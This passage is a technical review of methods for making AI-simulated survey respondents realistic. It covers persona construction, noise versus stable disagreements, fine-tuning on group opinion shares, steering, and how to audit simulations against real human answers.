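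Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview or with each other, but the profiles were still closely related to what the model had to predict. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. In the twin studies, many of the questions were on subjects the original questionnaire had barely touched. This difference in how closely the profiles matched the questions probably explains most of the difference between the two results, though the studies also used different models and measures. Profile length seems to matter less, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview.

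Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, also predicted people's answers from their other answers to the same survey, a long-running German household panel. Gemma 4 had the best result on the accuracy measure used for the American twins, at 0.788, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation with people's answers, at 0.59. Giving the models more of each person's answers improved the predictions, with diminishing returns, and the raw answers worked better than a written summary of the person.

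All of these profiles come from real people, which limits their use for the groups that models represent worst. A company that can't find enough Black Republicans to survey will also be unable to recruit enough of them for two-hour interviews. When a company can recruit enough people, the interviews may be worth the cost if it plans to reuse the twins for many questions.

### Details that a model makes up

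A model can also write the details itself, which costs almost nothing. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, prompted base models with requests such as "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 life stories. Their method, Anthology, then asks each story's narrator for their age, income and other traits several times, to estimate how likely each trait is. It matches a real survey respondent to a story using

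weight = P(same age) × P(same income) × … for all the traits

In the simplest version, each respondent gets the story with the highest weight. The model then answers the survey, with that story and the respondent's demographics in its prompt.

Moon and colleagues compared this with a biography that lists the respondent's traits and with a series of questions and answers about those traits. The table shows opinion distances on three Pew surveys and the human floor, which is the distance between two random halves of the real respondents.

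| Model and survey | Biography | Questions and answers | Life story | Human floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, food and medicine | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3 70B, politics | 0.348 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3 70B, AI | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.288 | 0.081 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, food and medicine | 0.260 | 0.347 | 0.247 | 0.057 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, politics | 0.359 | 0.429 | 0.392 | 0.091 |
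| Mixtral 8x22B, AI | 0.237 | 0.395 | 0.320 | 0.081 |

The headline improvement of up to 18% appears to come from comparing matched life stories with randomly assigned ones. Compared with the better of the two ordinary descriptions, life stories improved Llama's results by 3% to 10%. Mixtral did worse with life stories than with a plain biography on two of the three surveys. Every distance in the table is at least 2.9 times the human floor. On the food and medicine survey, life stories helped Llama with every race and age group tested, but it remained much less accurate for people who weren't white (0.311) and people aged 65 and over (0.303) than for the public as a whole.

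Anthology also needs a base model. Moon and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models wrote short, evasive life stories and were too positive and helpful when they answered as someone else. Their follow-up, *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), adds that invented people can carry over or amplify the biases in a base model's training data.

In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a strong bias of this kind in personas written by chat models. They started from census data on age, sex, race and state, and had six open models add more and more detail. The models first added measurable facts such as income, then added subjective traits such as political affiliation, and finally wrote free-form biographies. The more the models wrote, the further the simulated vote moved to the left. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the biographies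 and cast the votes, Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 presidential election.

The invented people were also more likely to prefer an expensive green car to a cheap ordinary one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to those questions, so only the election and survey results show an error. The biographies may help explain the error, since they were full of words like "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. One model, Yi-34B, leaned right instead.

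One of the main strengths of the first silicon samples was that Argyle and colleagues took the backstories from a representative survey, so only the model's guess at how each sort of person votes could be wrong. When a model also writes the backstories, the mix of people can be wrong too. Matching the census on age, sex, race and state doesn't prevent this, because a model can still give far too many 60-year-old white men in Ohio a progressive outlook.

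Extra attributes may even make personas more alike. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activations as it answered questions in different personas. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between personas fell from 14.38 for those with only age and gender to 5.90 for the most detailed ones. This evidence is indirect, because closer activations don't necessarily produce more similar answers. In a test of predicting customer behaviour, however, predictions were 61.8% accurate with age and gender alone, 52.7% with detailed customer profiles written by a model, and 50.7% with profiles written by experts.

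The apparent conflict with the interview results may come from how the personas were built. Bhattacharyya and colleagues combined attributes such as education and decision style, while Park and colleagues used what real people had said about related subjects. Attributes irrelevant to the question can dilute the effect of relevant ones. Zhou and colleagues found that a trait loses most of its effect inside a full profile, which suggests the same thing.

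### Purchases, film reviews and other surveys

Companies often have records of what people do even when they haven't interviewed them. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such records make useful personas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read one person's shopping history, film reviews or answers to a different survey, then wrote a persona and guessed the person's demographics. To simulate a group, the researchers took the 30 personas most confidently assigned to it, had the model adopt each one and estimate the probability of every answer, and averaged the estimates.

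These personas are rarely more accurate than a prompt with a single fact, such as "You are Male". On the General Social Survey, 15.1% of the answers from the single-fact prompt would have to change category to match the real distribution. The figure was 16.3% for personas from shopping histories, and 16.9% both for personas from film reviews and for a prompt with no information about the group.

Some of the error came from the model putting people in the wrong groups. When Lee and colleagues used people's real demographics to assign personas built from a Pew survey, the error on the General Social Survey fell from 18.4% to 15.9%, which was still no better than using the single fact. Personas outperformed the single fact when they were built from the same people's answers to at least 40% of the target survey and the model was also given their real demographics. With 80% of the questions, personas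 did better in all three random splits, by 0.8 to 2.0 points, and the advantage was largest for small groups.

Each group was defined by a single attribute, so the results don't show whether the method works for combinations like Black Republicans. They are consistent with the interview studies, where the improvement also came from answers on related subjects. A person's film reviews may reveal a lot about them but almost nothing about their views on welfare.

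### Why noise looks like a remedy

A researcher can try to add variety without lengthening the persona description. Two easy ways are to raise the model's temperature and to tell it that real people hold mixed views. Both can weaken the excessive correlations between simulated opinions, but largely by making each answer more random.

An invented example shows why this is a problem. Half the public are Democrats who say yes to two unrelated proposals, and half are Republicans who say no to both. The first remedy flips each answer with 30% probability every time a question is asked. The second gives each person a 30% chance of permanently disagreeing with their party on each issue.

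| | Correlation between the two issues | Correlation between the same person's answers on two occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the party | 1 | 1 |
| Random flips | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Lasting disagreements | 0.16 | 1 |

Both remedies lower the correlation between issues to (1 − 2 × 0.3)², or 0.16. A researcher who checked only that number couldn't tell them apart. But with random flips, 42% of the answers would change if the survey were repeated the next day.

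Bang, Kim and Min measured such changes in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. Real people who took the op-ed survey twice, ten days apart, switched sides on 8.1% of their answers. People simulated with Qwen3.8-27B switched on 14.9% to 18.1% under the rival methods, which included diversity instructions, higher temperatures and invented life stories. If a campaign polled these simulated people before and after showing them an advertisement, many would switch sides even if the advertisement had no effect.

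### Giving personas lasting disagreements with their party

Bang and colleagues propose Latent-Predisposition Personas (LPP), a method that starts with a real respondent's demographics, party and ideology and adds three things at random. With LPP, 7.4% of answers switched sides.

The first is political engagement. A quarter of the personas follow politics closely, 35% follow it somewhat and 40% rarely do. Six values follow, such as tradition, security and personal success, and each is "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important to the persona. People in the same party hold different values, which gives them a reason to disagree.

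The third addition states where the persona departs from its party on each issue in the survey. For each one, LPP draws a number z from a standard normal distribution. The persona's views are about the same as those of people who share its politics if |z| is below 0.4k, somewhat more liberal or conservative if |z| is between 0.4k and 1.2k, and noticeably more liberal or conservative if |z| is above 1.2k. The value of k is 0.6 for people who rarely follow politics and 1.6 for those who follow it somewhat. LPP states no departures for those who follow it closely, in keeping with Converse's finding that mostly politically engaged people have consistent belief systems. The resulting shares are as follows.

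| Engagement | About the same as the party | Somewhat different | Noticeably different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 34% | 47% |
| Middle | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| High | 100% | 0% | 0% |

One of the personas is a man in his thirties, a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics. He is noticeably more liberal on regulating banks and more conservative on taxes than most people like him.

After the model has answered, LPP sharpens the answer probabilities so that a persona gives nearly the same answer each time. It raises each probability to the power 1 ÷ 0.15 and rescales them to sum to one, which turns a 60–40 split into about 94–6. Sharpening makes the results worse with ordinary personas, because it pushes everyone in a party towards the same answers. It works in LPP because the personas already differ from each other.

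The last step, calibration, adjusts the answers to match published survey totals, either for the whole public or for each party. If 70% of the simulated public supports a policy and the published figure is 55%, LPP multiplies every persona's probability of support by 55 ÷ 70. The strongest supporters remain the strongest, but a persona that was certain to say yes now says yes only 79% of the time. Calibration therefore adds back some of the randomness that sharpening removed.

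Random answers lower correlations without worsening the score, so Bang and colleagues compared the methods at the same reliability, 90% of the human level. The correlation error in the table combines the differences between simulated and human correlations across all pairs of questions. The human floor is the error between two samples of real people.

| Model and survey | LPP | Best rival | Human floor |
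|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, op-ed study | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.10 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, federal spending | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Gemma, op-ed study | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.10 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Gemma, federal spending | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

LPP had the lowest error in all six cases. On the op-ed study with Qwen, its error above the human floor was about half that of the next-best method. Its lead was least certain on federal spending with Gemma, where it beat every other method in only 76% of the random half-samples. Without the matching, some other methods had slightly lower errors on the op-ed study with Qwen, but their answers were much less repeatable than people's.

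A longer prompt doesn't explain the gain. When Bang and colleagues replaced the engagement, values and departures with hobbies and daily routines, the error on the op-ed study with Qwen was 2.10, compared with 1.68 for the standard version of LPP. They also tried shifting the answer probabilities directly, without mentioning any departures in the prompt. At the same reliability as in the table, the error was 1.74 with Qwen, nearly as low as with the full method, but 2.46 with Gemma. So the stable differences accounted for most of the gain in Qwen, while Gemma needed them described in the prompt to produce coherent answers.

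### What the method depends on

LPP deals with flattening by creating incongruous personas, such as a strong Democrat with conservative views on taxes. Liu and colleagues found that models portray such people badly, and if the model defaults to the party's usual positions, the added variety disappears. Qwen and Gemma evidently followed the descriptions well enough to help, since leaving out the incongruous details increased the error in both.

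GPT-6.1-Sol had the opposite problem. It followed stated departures too closely, applying each one to every question on the same issue, which made its answers within an issue about twice as correlated as people's. With calibration to party totals, LPP's error was 2.22, compared with 1.91 for a baseline. With calibration only to totals for the whole public, LPP had the lower error, at 2.47 compared with 3.91. Bang and colleagues couldn't use sharpening because the model's interface gave no answer probabilities.

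The prompt also has to name every issue. When the prompt stated departures on only three of the op-ed study's five issues, the correlations between the other two and the rest of the survey stayed at 1.53 times the human level, practically the same as with ordinary personas. Naming every issue is manageable for a fixed questionnaire but much harder for a focus group, where any topic can come up.

The departures are random, so LPP can reproduce how much people disagree with their party and still be wrong about who disagrees. A real Democrat who wants lower taxes may get a persona with unusual views on veterans' care instead. The draws also ignore race, age and income. If an unusual view is more common among older Black Democrats than younger white ones, the draws won't reproduce that. Bang and colleagues say that LPP doesn't match individuals, and their subgroup measures concern party. All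 three surveys were also about American politics, where a party line is easy to define.

### Asking for the group's distribution

For some purposes, a researcher can skip simulating individuals and ask the model what percentage of a group, such as conservatives, would choose each answer. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that models describe a group's distribution of opinions more accurately than they simulate it. Their benchmark covers more than political questions and includes human performance on the same task. Grief-Albert and colleagues later found a similar pattern in chat models, which estimated group percentages well but exaggerated group differences when playing members.

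This avoids the flattening that occurs when the model plays one member at a time and always gives the likelier answer. The description can still be wrong, especially for groups the model knows little about.

A list of percentages also doesn't show how opinions combine, and a client can't use it to test a website or explore people's reasons in a focus group. But if the client only wants to know how a group would divide on one question, asking the model directly for the percentages is simpler and probably more accurate than creating a thousand personas.

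## Retraining the model

Most of the remedies so far change only the model's input. A researcher who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can instead train it further. Surveys are an obvious source of training data because they link a named group to its answers, which ordinary text rarely does.

### Training on a group's real answers

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a training set called SubPOP from 3,229 questions in Pew's American Trends Panel. It contains about 70,000 pairs of a group and a question, covering 22 groups such as Southerners, Hispanic people and conservatives. Each pair includes the share of the group that chose each option.

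In each training step, the model reads a group and a question. The group appears as an earlier survey question with its answer, for example a question about where the respondent lives, answered "South". The model's next-token probabilities for the option letters are its prediction, and the loss measures how far the prediction is from the real shares:

loss = sum over all options of human share × ln(human share ÷ model's probability)

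The loss is zero when the model's predicted distribution matches the group's. In the earlier example, conservatives' answers on military spending split .40, .30, .20 and .10. If the model predicts .80, .15, .04 and .01, the loss is 0.48. The two rarest answers add the most to it, because the model assigns only 5% probability to answers that 30% of the group gives. Training lowers the probability of "a great deal" and raises the other three, which counteracts flattening.

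Suh and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains small adapters added to them. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 17 million numbers. Its adapter is the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together have only about 65,000 numbers to train.

They then tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from other surveys and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey. The table shows opinion distances for the best prompt without training and for the trained model.

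| Model | Pew, best prompt | Pew, trained | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Spreading the answers evenly over the options would give a distance of 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, and the smallest untrained model was hardly better. After training, it beat the untrained model ten times its size. Suh and colleagues report reductions of up to 46%, but the distances in the table give reductions of 32% to 40% on the Pew questions and 34% to 42% on the General Social Survey. The best trained model's distance is still about three times the human floor, which is 0.031 on the Pew questions and 0.033 on the General Social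 Survey.

The gains depend on training the model on the share of each group that chose each answer. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on only each group's most common answer, the distance between its answers and the groups' answers on the Pew questions was 0.163, barely better than with no training. In the military example, the target would be 100% for "a great deal", so the training would teach the model to flatten the group by ignoring its other answers.

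Training on shares can also undo much of the damage from post-training. The chat version of Llama 2 7B started at 0.308 on the Pew questions, far worse than the base model's 0.173, but reached 0.109 after the same training. It recovered less on the General Social Survey, ending at 0.148 compared with 0.121 for the base model.

### New questions and new groups

A company would want to use a retrained model on questions nobody has asked yet. The Pew test questions were new to the models, but some of the topics weren't, since the training and test sets both include a survey on gender and leadership. The General Social Survey is a stricter test because another organisation writes it, and the gains there were just as large.

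The models also improved on groups they hadn't been trained on. SubPOP contains no age groups, but training Llama 2 7B on it closed 44.7% of the gap between the untrained model and the human floor for those groups, compared with 46.7% for groups in the training data. For people aged 65 and over, whom models have represented poorly since the earliest tests, the error fell from 0.195 to 0.115, still well above the human floor of 0.013.

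A model could achieve some of this improvement by predicting Americans in general more accurately. To check, Suh and colleagues named one education group in the prompt and compared the model's answers with those of every other education group. Among real people, groups with similar levels of education answer most alike. The trained model reproduced this pattern and the untrained one didn't, so training taught the model to use the group label.

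However, the training data included college graduates and people who hadn't finished high school, and most of the other education levels lie between these two. Predicting the levels in between is easier than predicting a group that combines two attributes, like Black Republicans. Each SubPOP group is defined by only one attribute, and Suh and colleagues list combinations of attributes as an open question.

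More training data would help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral's distance on the Pew questions to 0.07, still more than twice the human floor. Pew runs about 20 surveys a year, and SubPOP took about 60 questions from each one it used. At that rate, collecting the extra data from new Pew surveys alone would take more than 60 years.

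### When helping one group hurts another

SubPOP gives every group the same number of training examples, and all 22 groups benefited by similar amounts. Training on only the worst-represented groups can have very different results. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) wrote 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States that varied by sex, age and education. They compared the models' answers with World Values Survey responses on how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 10.

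The five personas that the Polish model Bielik-11B got most wrong were all American. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the model for 14 minutes on those groups' most common answers to 236 other questions, none about religion. After the training, the opinion distance for the five personas on the question about God fell by 16.8%.

It also rose by 50.2% for the Chinese personas, while the Slovak ones improved by 10.4%. Because the gains and losses partly offset each other, the average change across all untargeted personas wasn't statistically significant. After training, Bielik's five worst personas were all Chinese and aged 50 or over.

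The average answer to the question about religion is 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China. Training seems to have raised Bielik's answers for all personas, making them more accurate for religious countries but less accurate for China. Czolgowski and Iyasele think the model learned something about American culture from the other questions and applied it to religion. But a single test question can't distinguish this from a general tendency to give higher numbers, and the less accurate answers for Chinese personas suggest that this tendency is at least part of what the model learned.

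The same training failed on Qwen3-4B. Its five worst personas were Chinese, and training on their answers increased the error for them by 13.9%. Qwen is smaller and started with larger errors, so it's hard to say which caused the failure. Training on the most common answer probably didn't help either model, since it did little in Suh and colleagues' comparison. SubPOP's balanced data avoided this kind of trade-off within the United States, but nobody has shown that balanced data would be enough for countries as different as these.

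### Whether the answers fit together

A model can match the share of each group that gives each answer and still get the correlations between answers wrong. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support each of two policies, the parties are equally large, and within each party the two answers have a correlation of 0.15. Across the whole public, the correlation is then about 0.18. A model that reproduces only each party's shares and answers each question separately would give a correlation of 0.04, because nothing except party connects one persona's answers. Training only on shares could therefore easily make people's answers too weakly correlated, which is the opposite of the error prompted models tend to make.

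In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether matching a group's answers to each question also restores the relationships between answers to different questions. They used OpinionGPT, a set of adapters for the small model Phi-3, each trained on Reddit forums where one group answers questions, such as r/AskAGerman. For ten groups, they compared OpinionGPT with Phi-3 given an ordinary persona prompt, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey.

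OpinionGPT matched the answers to individual questions better than the persona prompt did for eight of the ten groups. Its answers were also more varied, often more so than people's, while the persona prompt's answers were too uniform. Williams and colleagues then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across the ten groups' average answers, to see, for example, whether groups that value religion more also respect authority more. The table shows how closely the simulated correlations followed the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

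| | Between questions | Between topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Persona prompt | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Human averages, shuffled | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Neither method came close, and the one that was better on single questions was worse here. That can happen because the differences between groups are often small. If two groups average 0.60 and 0.64 and a model gives them 0.63 and 0.61, both errors are 0.03, but the model puts the groups in the wrong order. Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT is prone to this because it uses a separate adapter for each group, and the adapters can drift apart.

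The result is weaker evidence against SubPOP than it might seem. OpinionGPT learned from Reddit posts, while SubPOP trains one adapter for all the groups on survey shares. The correlations also come entirely from group averages, so a model that got every average right would score perfectly even if it failed to connect the answers of individuals within a group, as in the example of the two policies. That failure is the one that matters most to someone simulating individual voters.

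### A method for unusual personas

Chu and colleagues designed their system, QuirkyMind, for personas whose views are unusual for their group. The personas come from seven Pew surveys. A typical one is a conservative who earns $50,000 to $60,000, and the model has to predict that person's answers to questions such as whether too few women hold top business positions.

QuirkyMind gives the model the persona both as text, which preserves the exact wording, and as a numerical summary. To make the summary, a separate program called a sentence encoder turns the persona and the question into one list of 384 numbers, which should change little if someone rewords the text. A small network then converts the list into 32 "soft tokens", which the language model processes like words even though they don't correspond to any. The summary is meant to keep the persona stable while the text supplies the details.

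Training then goes through a series of questions with the person's real answers and alternates between two losses. The first is contrastive. It compares the model's internal state with the meaning of each possible answer and rewards the model for being closest to the real one:

contrastive loss = −ln(e^(s of the real answer) ÷ sum of e^s over all the answers)

Here s is the cosine similarity between the state and an answer, divided by a constant. Suppose the constant is 0.2 and the similarities are 0.6 for the real answer and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for the others. The real answer's share is then about 60%, and the loss is 0.51. Training lowers the loss by moving the state towards the real answer and away from the rest.

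The second loss, which is generative, is the sum of −ln(probability) over the words of the real answer, so it falls as the model becomes more likely to write that answer. This step trains the network that produces the soft tokens. Finally, Chu and colleagues train LoRA adapters for the task itself. The original weights stay frozen throughout.

The contrastive step improves accuracy more than the generative step does. Averaged over the seven surveys, Llama's accuracy was 40.7% with the full method, 38.4% without the generative step and 27.2% without the contrastive one.

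Both losses reward the person's real answer, whether or not it is typical of their group. A persona that contains only ideology and income doesn't indicate that this particular conservative has an unusual view of women in business. QuirkyMind therefore has to predict that view, whereas Liu and colleagues stated it in their prompts.

### Whether QuirkyMind works

These are the accuracies before and after treatment. The last two columns come from the paper's appendix and show the gain in percentage points for people who gave their group's typical answer and for those who didn't.

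| Model | Before | After | Gain, congruous | Gain, incongruous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 40.7% | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.1% | 37.6% | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Mistral 3 8B | 27.4% | 38.9% | 12.1 | 11.4 |

These gains are 9.5 to 11.9 percentage points, which Chu and colleagues describe as 34% to 42% relative to a very low starting point. The treated models still get about six in ten answers wrong. The examples in the paper have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

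The method also helped congruous personas more than incongruous ones in all three models. The gap between the two was almost zero before treatment and 1.5 to 3.3 points after. So the appendix doesn't support the claim that QuirkyMind is especially good at unusual views.

Llama's reported gains are inconsistent if the two subsets make up the whole, because its overall gain of 11.9 points is larger than its gain in either subset. The discrepancy is in the politics survey, where treated Llama scores 48.4% in the main results but 17.9% and 12.3% on the two subsets in the appendix. If the appendix is correct, Llama's overall gain is closer to 7 points.

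The politics results are also suspicious because all three untreated models scored exactly 13.8%, which is hard to explain unless they ignored the persona and gave everyone the same fixed answers. With one earlier answer in the prompt, Llama and Qwen both averaged 30.5% with a standard deviation of 23.6, which is exactly what two runs scoring 13.8% and 47.2% would produce. Mistral scored 47.2% after treatment. It looks as if the models switched from one set of fixed answers to a more popular one, though only the individual predictions could confirm this. The politics survey accounts for about 40% of the overall improvement in Llama and Mistral.

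Chu and colleagues split their data by person, so a model could have learned which answers are popular. The test people were new, but the questions appear to have been the same 12 per survey used in training. The obvious comparison is a rule that always gives the group's most common answer. In the full dataset, 39.3% of cases were congruous. If each case is a single answer, that rule would be right about 39% of the time, roughly as often as the treated models. It would get every incongruous answer wrong, but a method that needs three stages of training should clearly beat it overall.

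The treated models' prompts also listed the person's earlier questions and answers, while the untreated models' prompts gave only the persona. In Park and colleagues' study, other survey answers raised accuracy by about nine points without any training. Adding one earlier answer raised Qwen's score from 28.1% to 34.5%, about two thirds of its total gain. Isolating the effect of QuirkyMind would require giving the untreated models the same full list of earlier answers.

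Chu and colleagues also claim that QuirkyMind avoids stereotyping, based on a test with PersonaChat, a set of invented personas for casual conversation. QuirkyMind produced the most varied text, but it scored 0.862 on the paper's measure of caricature, described earlier, where higher means more exaggerated. Plain LoRA training, the simplest alternative, scored 0.725. Only one of the three rival methods did worse than QuirkyMind, at 0.873.

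The researchers also had the models write free-text statements, and scored them for varied wording and overlap with a reference text. They didn't check which side each statement took, so we still don't know whether QuirkyMind would help a liberal persona argue for a larger military.

### Learning from one person's answers at a time

Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction tuning makes models worse at adapting to a particular person. As a remedy, they propose Spectrum Tuning, which trains a base model on more than 90 tasks with no single right answer, such as predicting one person's survey responses or writing poems of a certain kind.

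Each training example contains a description of the task followed by a series of inputs and outputs from the same source, in random order. For a survey, these are one person's questions and answers. The model has to predict each output from the description and everything before it, and the loss counts only the outputs. For the first answer, the model has only the description and the question, so its best prediction matches how people's answers are distributed. For later answers, it can also use the person's earlier ones. Training goes through the data only once, because repeated passes would let the model memorise the answers and become overconfident. Training omits the description one time in five, so the model also has to learn from the examples alone.

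The table shows the results for individual respondents to the World Values Survey, which wasn't in the training data. The first number is the loss and the second is the accuracy.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.50, 42.1% | 4.10, 40.4% | 1.36, 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.74, 41.1% | 4.35, 40.6% | 1.48, 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57, 41.6% | 1.76, 39.4% | 1.42, 41.7% |

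Spectrum Tuning mostly improved the probabilities the models assigned to answers rather than their top choices. Across five multiple-choice tasks and three models, the tuned model's loss was lower than the base model's in 14 of 15 comparisons, but its accuracy was higher in only three and lower in two. This still helps when simulating a public, because the probabilities determine how varied the answers are. On free text, the tuned models usually did no better than the base models, which were already much better than the instruction-tuned ones.

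Unlike training on group shares, this method can teach a model how one person's answers relate to each other. If people who want lower taxes also tend to want less regulation, the model can lower its loss by using a person's answer about taxes to predict their answer about regulation. In principle, it could then simulate a person by generating one answer at a time and adding each to the prompt. The accuracy figures don't show whether the answers of a thousand people simulated this way would have realistic correlations, which would have to be checked against a real survey.

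The main practical drawback is that the retrained model is not a chat model. Its input is a description and a list of examples, so it suits surveys better than interviews or user tests. Retraining also requires a base model, which rules out frontier systems.

### Changing activations directly

It's also possible to steer a model without retraining it, by changing its activations while it answers. A common recipe is to run the model on two sets of prompts, such as conservative and liberal personas, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. The difference is a direction, and the researcher adds some amount of it as the model writes:

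new activations = old activations + strength × direction

Lu and colleagues used this kind of intervention in their experiments with the assistant axis, but they didn't test it on simulated survey groups.

One direction per group might not fix flattening, because applying the same shift to every conservative persona would move them all the same way, as training did with Bielik's answers about God. The shift might correct the group's average without making its members any less alike. Varying its strength between personas would add some variety, but only along that one direction.

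Shifting one trait may also change others in unwanted ways. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) found this in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, where they steered personality with prompts rather than activations. They told GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 to be high or low in one of six traits, such as agreeableness, and then gave them a 100-item personality test. The named trait nearly always moved in the intended direction.

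To see what happened to the other five, they calculated

coupling = change in another trait ÷ change in the named trait

and compared it with the relationship between the same two traits among 25,914 people. For example, if people who are one standard deviation more agreeable are on average 0.3 more honest, the human coupling is 0.3. If a prompt raises a model's agreeableness by 2 and its honesty by 1.6, the model's coupling is 0.8, an error of 0.5.

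| Model | Average error, trait lowered | Average error, trait raised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

When the prompt lowered one trait, the other traits changed in roughly the directions we'd expect from people. When the prompt raised a trait, that resemblance disappeared in all three models, and in GPT-4o-mini the other traits tended to change in the opposite directions.

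Part of the difference could come from how the coupling is calculated. If a model already describes itself as agreeable, a prompt can raise the trait only slightly, and dividing by that small change inflates the coupling. Llama's conscientiousness hardly moved when the prompt asked for more of it, so Feng and colleagues left that case out. They also repeated the analysis without the division and found the same pattern, which makes this explanation less likely. A more basic limitation is that the human figures describe differences between people, not what would happen if someone became more agreeable.

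To simulate a population, though, a model has to reproduce the differences between people. A researcher who asks for a hundred highly agreeable customers may get the right level of agreeableness but not notice that the simulated customers also have a combination of honesty, anxiety and curiosity that is rare among agreeable people.

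## Testing and correcting simulations with human answers

None of these remedies makes simulated groups match real ones so closely that researchers can skip checking the simulations. An audit compares a simulation's answers with those of real members of the group. A small sample of human answers can also correct a simulated average, but this usually saves few interviews.

### Choosing the subgroup and the questions

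An audit should cover the groups and questions that matter to the decision the simulation will inform. If a company wants to know how older Black Democrats would react to a price rise, it should test the simulation on older Black Democrats and on questions about prices. A good score for the whole public on political questions would be very weak evidence that the simulation can predict that reaction.

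The auditor then must check that there are enough real respondents. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, planned subgroup checks on two experiments about people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they read. In one experiment, only one of 400 combinations of question and group had enough respondents, and in the other none did. Their usual minimum was 30 people, and even a sample of that size has a margin of sampling error of about 18 points.

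Testing a simulation with old survey questions is risky because the model's training data may include the published results. Questions from an unpublished survey, or from one published after the training data ends, are safer.

Next, the auditor calculates how much more common each stance is in the group than in a comparison group, and uses the results to sort the stances into congruous and incongruous. This step should use half of the human respondents, and the test should use the other half. Otherwise, a stance that looks rare in the sample by chance will go on the incongruous list and will also look rare in the test.

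The model should answer as each persona twice, once with the stance in the prompt and once without, so that the audit can test separately for ignored views and flattening. The audit should also report results for congruous and incongruous personas separately. If 90% of the personas are congruous and the model expresses the stances of 95% of them but of only 30% of the incongruous ones, the combined score is still 88.5%.

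### Averages, spread, correlations and reliability

For the personas with no stated stance, the audit has four comparisons. The following order is best because a simulation can pass one comparison and still fail the next.

Testing a simulation against human answers starts with comparing each group's average answer and the gap between the groups' averages. The next step is to compare the spread of answers within each group, including whether the simulation uses the whole scale. On an immigration question with eleven positions, real respondents used all of them, but Chidichimo and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol used only positions 6 to 10.

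The auditor should next calculate the correlations between questions, both within each group and across the whole public. The within-group correlations are needed because two issues on which Democrats and Republicans differ will correlate across the public even if views on them are unrelated within each party.

The last comparison is test-retest reliability. Bang, Kim and Min, in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, calculate it for each question as the between-person share of answer variance:

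reliability = variance between people's average answers ÷ (variance between people's average answers + average variance within a person's answers)

Here a person's average answer is the average of the answers a persona would give if asked the same question many times. If the model's answer probabilities are available, the auditor can calculate both variances from them. Otherwise, each persona has to answer at least twice in separate conversations, and the correlation between the two sets of answers estimates the same quantity.

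These three invented publics all report 60% support for a policy:

| Simulated public | Variance between people | Variance within a person | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says yes 60% of the time | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Half say yes 90% of the time, half 30% | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 60% always say yes, 40% never do | 0.24 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, nobody has an opinion of their own. The public in the bottom row is also unrealistic, since real people sometimes change their answers. The target is therefore the reliability of real respondents who answered the same question twice. Bang and colleagues point out that this measure slightly understates how consistent people are, because some change their minds between the two surveys.

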